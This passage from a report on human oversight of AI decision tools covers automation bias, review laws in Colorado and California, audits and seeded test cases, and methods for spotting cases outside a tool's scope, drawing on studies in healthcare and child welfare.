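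A total error count gives every error equal weight, but errors are seldom equally bad. If the reviewers in the 40% example caught 20 missed heart attacks and added 19 unnecessary ambulance trips, they did far more good than the drop from 50 errors to 49 suggests. They did more harm than good if they prevented 20 unnecessary trips but missed 19 heart attacks that the tool had caught. An organisation should therefore count dangerous misses and needless alarms separately.

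### People with a tool, compared with either alone

A vendor's report that doctors do better with its tool than without it does not show that they do better than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a fairly small gap.

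The average covers two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising the AI's mistakes, while people who are worse at it have less basis for choosing between their answer and the AI's.

The comparison is also demanding, because a hospital that has just bought a tool often does not know whether its doctors or the tool will do better on its own patients. If it relied on the wrong one alone, it could get worse results than by using both.

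Trials with chatbots have since shown a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and found no statistically significant improvement in their reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* summarises two later trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

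Most of these trials used written cases, which favours the AI because somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided which facts to include. The trials do not measure a doctor's ability to correct the tool by noticing a symptom that nobody recorded. Researchers have to study people at work to find out how much that matters.

### When call screeners caught wrong scores

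A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

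The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history in the records could look as if it had none and get a score that was too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers used their own judgement as well as the scores. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30% otherwise. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited in this range, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had recognised real need.

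Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool called for a mandatory investigation, they sent 66% of the reports to an investigator. They still sent 57% when the tool called for one but the correct score would not have required it. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear difference for families whose scores were too high.

The workers had information that the tool lacked. They heard or read what the caller said, while the score came only from administrative records. They could also open those records, which still held the correct history that the tool had counted as zero. If a caller described a frightened child and the file showed earlier investigations, a low score would have looked odd.

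The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have mattered, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

The Ohio State participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results and still followed misleading predictions, so access to other evidence does not fully explain why reviewers catch mistakes. Allegheny's workers also had more experience, were dealing with real children, and had information from outside the tool's data. Nobody has tested these differences separately in an experiment, so an organisation cannot be sure which ones it needs to copy.

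The Allegheny study also tests only one kind of mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, and many of the differences were small. When a family's records are correct but the prediction is still wrong, the records may mislead the worker too, and the call might be her only warning.

A randomised trial in child protection provides better evidence that people and a tool can reduce harm together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases in which workers decided which reports to investigate, and gave the workers algorithmic support in some of them. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that they paid more attention to information that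 complemented the algorithm's.

This result is valuable because the researchers measured injuries rather than just whether workers agreed with a score. But the trial compared workers with and without the tool, so it does not directly show how the tool would have performed alone. Grimon and Mills estimated this from their data and concluded that workers using the tool would be more efficient and fairer than full automation.

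### Can a review requirement make a bad tool acceptable?

A review requirement can do harm if it persuades an organisation to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and policies from around the world. He argues that they assume, without testing it, that people can do the checking asked of them, while most research suggests that people cannot do it reliably. The policies then give false reassurance, and agencies adopt flawed tools because they expect a person to catch the errors.

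His examples from policing and the courts show reviewers both trusting a tool too much and wrongly overriding it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk tools that recommended releasing defendants, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A rule that only encourages judges to disagree with the tool more often would not help those defendants.

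Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because it would help them make better decisions, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is only a reason to use the score if it changes some sentences, and in that case the court could not rely on the judge's independence to make the score's errors harmless.

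He says a tool that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped. He would require a government agency to justify any high-stakes tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

One objection to Green is that without review, nobody can stop an error before it hurts someone. He accepts much of this, and says that governments should not simply abandon human oversight and rely on algorithms alone. He also cites the Allegheny study as an exception to his general finding. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping if it covers experienced workers who have their own information, but he is right that a written requirement for review doesn't show that a particular group of reviewers can oversee an algorithm.

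Review also helps more when a tool breaks than when it works normally. In the 1,000-case example, reviewers who caught 40% of errors barely changed the total number of errors. If a database fault raised the tool's errors from 50 to 300 and the same reviewers still caught 40%, they would stop 120 errors and wrongly override 14 of the 700 correct outputs. That would leave 194 errors, compared with 300 without review. A sudden rise in overrides might also alert the organisation to the fault.

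That is a good reason to keep reviewers for a tool that is already safe enough to use, but not to buy one that would be safe only if reviewers caught most of its errors. A hospital considering such a tool should first test whether its own staff can catch the errors, using cases with known answers. Without that test, it should assume that many of the tool's errors will reach patients.

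## How can review be made real, and how can an organisation check that it is?

A reviewer can meet many written requirements just by clicking "approve". Colorado and California have passed laws that specify what a reviewer must do, and engineering licences have long limited what an engineer may sign. An organisation that borrows such wording still has to give its reviewers a job they can realistically do, and test whether they catch wrong recommendations.

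### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the tool's output
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

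The duty to consider primary evidence is the most useful of these because an inspector can check it. If a reviewer must read the doctor's letter before she confirms a cut in home nursing, the file can show whether she opened it. It is much harder to establish whether she "defaulted" to the output, since a careful reviewer will also agree with a good tool most of the time.

The law gives people a right to this review only if a decision has gone against them and they ask for it, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It also leaves out many organisations whose tools affect safety. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt, and the state's Department of Law says the Act does not apply to state and local governments. Most hospitals and county hotlines will therefore not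 have to follow the definition, though they can still adopt it.

The department adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI developer xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the Act, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

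Organisations could borrow wording from the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). It proposed that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer could not use any automated decision-making tool to help with the review, and would have to justify in writing the decision to approve, modify or override the output. The department revised the human-review duties in October, so the August text is not a statement of the law.

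One of the draft's examples would be dangerous to copy in safety work. When a shopper asks for review after a tool refuses her a store credit card, the reviewer only has to confirm that the tool worked as intended and that her credit score was below the cutoff. That may be adequate for a store card, but a triage tool can work as intended and still be wrong about a patient, so safety reviewers have to check the case as well as the software.

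The August draft also mistakenly treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would also reverse many decisions. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, had argued in July that what matters is a person's practical ability and authority to override a tool, not whether she routinely does so.

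The Chamber is right that frequent agreement proves nothing, but its test is too easy to pass. Spanish police officers can raise VioGén's ratings, but that doesn't show whether they would notice a rating that was too low.

An organisation may also gain from exaggerating how good its reviews are. California's new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business that claims to meet this test escapes the rules for that tool. Colorado has no such exemption, and a tool can remain covered there even if a person reviews every output, according to Bryan Cave Leighton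 Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

### Corroboration under California's SB 947

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers only decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, but its central rule would suit many safety decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to make these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must "corroborate the decision" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

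Under most review requirements, a recommendation stands unless the reviewer finds something wrong with it, so a tired reviewer who does nothing lets it through. SB 947 instead excludes an output from the decision unless someone has found support for it. In a dispute, the employer has to show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law.

Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) expects disputes over what "primarily relies" means, since the law does not define it. A safety rule should avoid the phrase and name the recommendations it covers. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate an output from the same data that produced it. That would catch a sum that someone added up wrongly, but not a missing record or a sign that nobody entered. A care agency could borrow the rule in this form: *No one may reduce a person's visits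 on the tool's recommendation until an assessor has confirmed, from evidence the tool did not use, that the person can manage safely with fewer. If she cannot confirm it, the visits stay as they are.*

The rule suits recommendations that take protection away, but applying it to warnings would be reckless. If a ward alarm signals sepsis and the nurse cannot yet find anything to support it, she should order blood tests rather than discard the alarm.

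### What an engineer's seal means

In the United States, state licensing laws require an engineer who seals a drawing to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which usually means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control". Some states let an engineer adopt work that someone else began, but expect her to check it thoroughly enough to take responsibility for it as her own.

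The society's ethics board has applied this idea to AI. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only briefly. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the software.

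Responsible charge applies earlier than Colorado's definition or SB 947, because the engineer's duties begin before there is any output to review. She chooses the loads and assumptions, decides which calculations the software may do, and plans how to check them. Suppose an AI tool recommends postponing a crane inspection by six months. An engineer in responsible charge would have decided beforehand which wear measurements the tool must receive and how much wear rules out a delay. If she sees only "low risk" and a button, she has no control over the work and should not sign.

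The idea is harder to apply where professionals do not choose the tool or its settings. A triage nurse, for example, has no say in how a vendor builds a model. Her hospital can give a named senior clinician control over the tool, including the power to set thresholds and switch it off, while the nurse remains responsible for her own decisions about patients.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

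If a reviewer writes down her own view before seeing the tool's recommendation, the recommendation cannot influence that view. She also leaves evidence of what she would have decided without the tool, which investigators lacked in the VioGén cases.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a hospital that chooses software based on staff preferences may reject the safest option.

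The benefit is less clear for professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording the answer did not lengthen the task.

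Making reviewers more sceptical of every recommendation helps when the tool is weak but can do harm when it is strong. In the 1,000-case example from the previous section, the tool makes 50 errors. Reviewers catch 40% of them but wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations, which leaves 49 errors. Suppose that having reviewers record their own answer first raises the catch rate to 50% and wrong overrides to 3%. That would leave about 54 errors, more than with no review. The change could still be worthwhile if the additional errors caught mattered more than the additional wrong overrides.

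Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's recommendation also loses much of the time the tool saves, because they have to work through every case without it. An organisation can limit this measure to recommendations where an error would do the most harm, plus a random sample of the others. The sample can be used to check how often staff change their minds towards the tool's recommendation, and whether they are right to.

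### Evidence and time

A form can require the reviewer to name at least one relevant fact that the tool did not have. A home care assessor might name something a client's daughter said on the phone, and a nurse might name the colour of the patient's skin. The Allegheny call screeners had this kind of information, but their experience does not prove that such a form would help. Gathering the extra fact slows each case.

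Reviewers need time to check a recommendation, but time alone is not enough. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had about twelve and a half minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled many of them. ICO's *Human review*, a checklist from Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. It sets no figure for caseload, so an organisation has to work one out from its own timings.

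The organisation then has to decide what happens when more cases arrive in a day than the reviewer can handle. If nobody has settled this, she will probably speed up and only glance at the cases at the end of the queue. A written limit on her daily cases makes the shortage visible to managers, who can bring in another reviewer or let the less dangerous recommendations wait.

### Reasons for agreeing

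If a reviewer has to give reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for overriding it, she can no longer save work by agreeing. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also called for the reasons to be specific to the evidence, rather than a general description of how the tool works.

Some experimental evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. This was a laboratory study of accountability in general, so it does not show that a text box on a form has the same effect.

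Written reasons can quickly become a formality. An assessor who types "agree, consistent with notes" 40 times a day spends half an hour on it without showing that she reviewed anything. She could also ask a chatbot to write the reasons, in which case a second tool would be checking the first. Managers can search for repeated phrases, and they can reduce the work by asking for one sentence that names the deciding fact. For low-risk recommendations, it may be better to require no reason than to collect thousands that nobody reads.

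### A second reviewer

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on who can override a recommendation. For the same 1,000 cases, suppose that two reviewers each catch 40% of the tool's errors and wrongly reject 2% of its correct recommendations. Assume also, generously, that they judge every case independently.

| Arrangement | Tool's errors that remain | Errors that reviewers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
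| One reviewer | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 42 | Fewer than 1 | About 42 |

If either reviewer can override the tool, they correct more of its errors, but the reviewers' own mistakes double and total errors rise. If both must agree to override it, total errors fall, but 42 of the tool's 50 errors go uncorrected. When a tool might wrongly send a caller to the non-urgent queue, an organisation would normally let either reviewer upgrade the call and accept the extra false alarms. When a face match could lead to an armed arrest, it would want both reviewers to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, as the EU AI Act requires for some uses.

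Real pairs will usually do worse than these figures because the same misleading recommendation can fool both people. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

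The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's verdict, or she may defer to the first reviewer as well as to the AI. Even then, each case takes twice the staff time. Reviewing every recommendation twice would be wasteful when one reviewer with better evidence might catch more errors.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations are the least reliable of these measures. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The dermatologists who checked CORA's sources also went wrong most often when they thought a source supported a wrong answer.

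An explanation can still help if it gives the reviewer something to check against the facts. "Low risk because no previous reports" would have helped an Allegheny worker who had the family's long file open, because she could have checked the reason against the file. A coloured bar or a fluent paragraph gives her nothing to check. An organisation can test an explanation on its own reviewers before paying for it, and should count how often it leads them to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

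Warning cues did better in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial mentioned in the previous section. But a doctor who has seen the same cue every day for a year may stop noticing it, so a hospital that adopts cues should measure their effect again later.

### Why the override rate misleads

Managers often use the override rate, the percentage of recommendations that reviewers reject, to judge whether review is working. The rate is easy to calculate, but it can be almost identical for excellent and harmful reviewers. The table shows three teams that each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

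| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 19 | 0 | 39 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Errors after review | 49 | 10 | 89 |

Team B removes four-fifths of the errors. Team A removes a net total of one, and Team C adds 39. A target for the override rate would make this worse, because a team told to reach 5% can do so by rejecting a few more recommendations at random.

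The override rate has some uses. If a tool is known to be wrong about 5% of the time and a team has overridden nothing in 1,000 cases, the team is catching none of its errors. A sudden rise may mean that the tool has broken. A reviewer whose rate is far from her colleagues' deserves a closer look, because she may be careless or may be the only one reviewing carefully.

A useful log records more than the reviewer's final decision. The ICO asks for a record of overrides, the reasons for them, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision. The Colorado Department of Law's draft adds the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, and the evidence available to them. An organisation should also log the direction of each override. For example, a care agency has a different problem if its assessors override only to cut visits than if they override only to restore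 them.

### Review times

An organisation can use review times to find approvals given without a real review. If a care file takes ten minutes to read and an assessor approved the recommendation after 20 seconds, she did not read the file for that decision. If the median review time falls from nine minutes in the morning to one minute after four o'clock, that suggests the caseload is too large, which the agency can fix without blaming anyone.

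Long review times are little proof of careful review, because an assessor may leave a file open while she is at lunch, or on purpose if she learns that managers monitor the times. Records of which documents she opened are somewhat better evidence, though she may not have read them. A short review can also be adequate, since an experienced nurse may need only a few seconds to see that a man is seriously ill. Managers should use short times to choose cases for a closer look, and should not set a minimum time, because assessors will learn to wait until it has passed.

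### Outcome audits

To find out what reviewers miss, somebody has to check the recommendations they accepted. In an outcome audit, experts examine a random sample of finished cases and decide which recommendations were wrong.

Suppose auditors examine all 39 of Team A's overrides and find that 20 were right. They then examine 200 of the 961 accepted recommendations and find six that were wrong. At that rate, the team missed about 29 errors across all 961. Team A's estimated catch rate is therefore 20 out of 49, or 41%, close to the true 40%.

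The estimate is rough because another random sample of 200 could easily have contained three wrong recommendations, which would put the catch rate at about 58%, or ten, which would put it at about 29%. Repeating the audit every month and combining the results narrows the range. The ICO advises organisations to document the sampling method, sample size and tolerable error rate in a test plan. Managers who set the tolerable rate after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one they have already met.

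Auditors can reduce hindsight bias by judging each file before they see the outcome or the tool's recommendation. A good override can also remove the evidence that it was needed. When a nurse rejects a "low" score and the patient recovers because a doctor treated him in time, the record may look as if the score was right. An auditor who relies only on deaths and injuries would count the nurse's correct decision as a false alarm.

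### What seeded cases can prove

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong recommendation, which an organisation places among a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether she catches it. Airport security has done this for years. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the screener learns that the image was a test after she responds. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

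Seeding avoids the long wait for outcomes because the organisation already knows the right answer. But even if reviewers catch all 60 of 60 seeded cases, their true miss rate may not be zero. A team that misses 5% of such cases would still catch all 60 by chance about one time in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). So with 95% confidence, the miss rate is no higher than about 5%.

| Result | Highest miss rate consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
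|---|---|
| 5 caught out of 5 | 45% |
| 60 caught out of 60 | 5% |
| 57 caught out of 60 | 12% |
| 300 caught out of 300 | 1% |

A perfect team result is therefore weak evidence about any one reviewer. If 12 reviewers share the 60 cases, each sees only five, and a reviewer who misses 20% of errors still has about a one in three chance of catching all five.

These figures are also reliable only if the seeded errors resemble the tool's real ones. An obvious error, such as a "low" score for an unconscious patient, will overstate how often reviewers catch real errors. The best source of seeds is the organisation's own past mistakes, shown with the recommendation the tool gave. Seeds should include scores that are too low and scores that are too high, because the Allegheny workers caught the first kind much more often than the second. They should also include cases where the tool raised no alert,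 because a reviewer who opens only alerts will never see them.

An organisation also needs to include correct recommendations in the test. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, so the organisation can identify her only from cases in which the tool was right.

Planting test errors too often can make reviewers look better than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people looking for tools in pictures of cluttered objects missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If a team handles 1,000 recommendations a month, 50 of them wrong, then planting 60 more errors in one month would more than double the number it meets. Spreading those 60 over a year would raise the number by only a tenth. The extra vigilance that frequent test errors produce is welcome,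 but the catch rate measured during that period no longer applies once the planting stops.

### Seeding live work safely

Testing screeners with a fake weapon in an X-ray image hurts nobody, because the image disappears and the screener can still inspect the real bag. Tests in other workplaces need more safeguards. At Kenwood High School, a test gun alert sent to everyone who received the real ones could have brought armed police, as the false alarm did. Before running such a test, a school has to make sure that the alert reaches only the reviewers and that no one can act on it outside the building.

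An organisation should almost never test reviewers by changing the recommendation for a real person who is waiting for help. If the reviewer misses the error, the organisation has caused the harm it was trying to prevent. It can instead replay a closed case with identifying details removed. If only a live case will do, a second qualified person should already know the right answer and be able to step in before anyone acts on the recommendation.

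Test cases, even replayed ones, take reviewers' time away from real patients. While a reviewer spends three minutes on a fictitious caller, a woman with chest pain may be waiting, so an emergency service should set seeding to stop automatically when the queue passes a certain length. It should also delete the test cases afterwards, because they may otherwise end up in a patient's file or in the data that the developer uses to retrain the tool.

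Seeding test cases on a screen cannot test judgements that depend on seeing the patient. To find out whether nurses will override a "low" score for a man who is grey and sweating, a hospital has to use an actor or a training ward. That costs more and tests fewer people, and the nurses know they are in an exercise.

Staff should know that seeding takes place, but not when. Secret tests that lead to discipline would teach reviewers to reject anything odd and hide their doubts from managers. When a reviewer misses an error, it is usually better to ask what she could see and how long she had, then change the screen or the caseload. If she keeps missing errors after that, she needs retraining or different work. The ICO advises organisations to have a way to re-review or overturn decisions if one reviewer goes wrong. Her earlier real cases should go through that process first.

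## How is a case outside the tool's scope recognised?

When someone uses a tool on a patient outside its scope, the output usually looks normal and can mislead even reviewers who catch most of the tool's ordinary mistakes. For example, the scope of NEWS2 excludes pregnant women, but if a nurse adds up a score for one, the chart still gives a total and a risk label. To recognise such cases, an organisation needs a written scope precise enough to check, software that tests each case, and staff who know what the software will miss.

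### Writing a scope that someone can check

The scope statement "Supports triage of adults" is too vague to apply because it leaves unclear whether a 17-year-old counts as an adult and whether a nurse may use the tool to decide who can go home. The table gives a more specific version for an invented emergency department tool.

| Part of the scope | Condition | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
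| Purpose | Orders the list of patients waiting for a doctor; staff may not use it to send anyone home | Nurse in charge |
| Users | Nurses who have passed the department's triage course | Login |
| People covered | Aged 16 or over, according to a recorded date of birth | Software |
| Required inputs | All six NEWS2 readings, taken within the past 15 minutes | Software |
| Setting | This hospital's emergency department, with the listed monitors | Software checks the location, technicians check the monitors |
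| Time frame | Predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours; each ranking expires after 30 minutes | Software |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, spinal cord injury, transfer from another hospital | Nurse answers yes, no or unknown to each |

The scope must also cover unknown answers. An unconscious man may arrive without papers, and a woman may not know that she is pregnant. If the software reads a blank box as "no", it will treat both cases as within scope. It is safer to treat "unknown" as outside the scope until someone finds out the answer.

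A list of permitted inputs is useful too, because adding an input can turn a tool into a different product. In one of the FDA's examples, software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment from her diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software unless it also analyses her brain scans. A hospital that connects a new data source to an approved tool should treat the tool's scope as undefined until someone has tested the combination.

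A hospital can draw much of its scope statement from the facts that the FDA wants developers to disclose, particularly who was in the studies. It should then count how many of last year's patients each condition in the statement would have excluded. A rule that requires all six readings may exclude the sickest patients, because their nurses were too busy treating them to record everything. That may still be the right rule, but the hospital needs to know how many such patients to expect.

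### General-purpose language models

The developer of a general-purpose language model does not usually say which patients it suits, so a hospital using one has to write the scope itself. Listing the permitted tasks and excluding everything else is easier than foreseeing every bad use. For example, if the only permitted task is "summarise an adult patient's clinic letters for the doctor about to see that patient", ranking patients by urgency is outside the scope. The scope should also name the model's version, because the developer can replace the model without the hospital changing anything.

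Instructing the model to refuse questions about children is a weak safeguard, because language models seldom decline and it may answer anyway. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight models that accept images whether pictures from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Each model answered more than 99% of the questions, although "unsure" would have counted as passing the case to a clinician. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), citing two other studies from the same year, reports that medical models rarely abstain when it matters clinically.

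A form in front of the model works better. The nurse picks a task from a menu and enters the patient's age, and ordinary software blocks out-of-scope requests before any text reaches the model. A reviewer is still needed, because the nurse can enter one patient's age and then describe another patient. The hospital rarely has access to the model's training data, so it cannot easily tell whether a case resembles that data and has to build its own test cases for each permitted task.

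### Eligibility rules and missing data

The simplest way to detect an out-of-scope case is to have ordinary code check it against the tool's scope conditions and withhold the output if any condition fails. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI components with simpler, conventionally engineered ones, because nobody understands how a machine-learning model works well enough to guarantee its behaviour. An engineer can fully test a rule that blocks patients under 16, and the rule works the same way whatever the model does.

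Developers can take some of a tool's limits from its training data. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes research software that combines the results of brain-imaging experiments. The software predicted poorly on one real dataset, in which some experiments reported far more brain locations than any in the training data. The researchers therefore limit it to datasets of 10 to 150 experiments, with no more than 300 subjects in each. A hospital could ask a vendor for similar ranges for age, weight and each blood test.

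Missing data needs a separate check before the software fills the gaps. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied 44,837 patients in three Dutch intensive care units and replaced missing values with medians or other fixed values, as is common in such research. A median makes a patient look typical. If nobody measured a man's albumin, a protein in the blood, the model receives an ordinary value for him and later checks won't detect anything odd. The false zeros in Allegheny County caused a similar problem.

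Eligibility rules catch only the problems that somebody thought of. For example, a 40-year-old with a rare poisoning would pass every condition in the table above if their readings were complete.

### Does the case resemble the training data?

Out-of-distribution detection tests for unfamiliar cases that no rule describes. Many tests represent each case as a list of numbers and measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. Dam and colleagues used an autoencoder, a model that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it. Theirs was trained only on patients from one hospital, so it reconstructs data from similar patients well and data from unusual patients badly. The size of the error therefore serves as an unfamiliarity score. Another approach is to train several versions of the same tool and flag cases where their outputs differ.

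Someone then has to choose the score above which a case is flagged. If a hospital sets the cutoff so that 1% of familiar patients exceed it, a department that sees 300 such patients a day will get about three false flags a day. A lower cutoff would catch more unfamiliar cases but produce more false flags, and staff who see too many will start to dismiss them.

The tool can also be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a familiar one. A scan may look unusual because of a harmless border around the image, while a patient with ordinary readings may have an illness that the readings don't reveal. Unfamiliarity is a reason for a person to look at the case, but a low unfamiliarity score doesn't show that the output is right.

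### Calibrated confidence

A tool's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. An organisation can then accept answers with confidence above some cutoff and pass the others to a person.

Confidence cutoffs failed badly in the brain scan study. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used 3,888 images from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers. On the patients' images, no cutoff kept errors to 5% for any of the eight models, even when the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit, one model could handle 24% of the images and the others at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a model with extra medical training, missed more than half of the abnormal images, although its average stated confidence was 95%.

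Better calibration would not have helped. Recalibrating a tool might change every "95%" to "60%", but it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so a cutoff still separates the same groups. The models' confidence mostly reflected which answer they gave. Gemma-4-12B, for example, was about 97% confident when it reported a tumour, whether or not there was one.

The study tested open models on single images without the patient's history, so larger commercial models given a full scan might do better. But a hospital that tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly on healthy people would have concluded that it was fairly safe, and could easily have approved the wrong tool. The model kept its errors below 20% on the healthy volunteers while handling every case itself, but it found only 4% of the abnormal images from patients.

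### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. For past patients with known outcomes, the developer records the probability the tool gave to each patient's true outcome, then finds the probability cutoff that would have included the true outcome for 90% of them.

Suppose that cutoff is 30%. For each new patient, the software lists every outcome that the tool considers at least 30% likely. A man with a 10% risk of dying gets the set "survives". A woman with a 40% risk gets "survives or dies". The tool cannot separate the two outcomes, so her case goes to a person. With a cutoff above 50%, some patients would get an empty set, and their cases should also go to a person.

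The 90% is mathematically guaranteed if new patients come from the same population as past ones, but it is an average and can hide a dangerous failure. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the method on intensive care records from 82 hospitals. In one version, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so software that predicted survival for everyone would have been right about as often overall.

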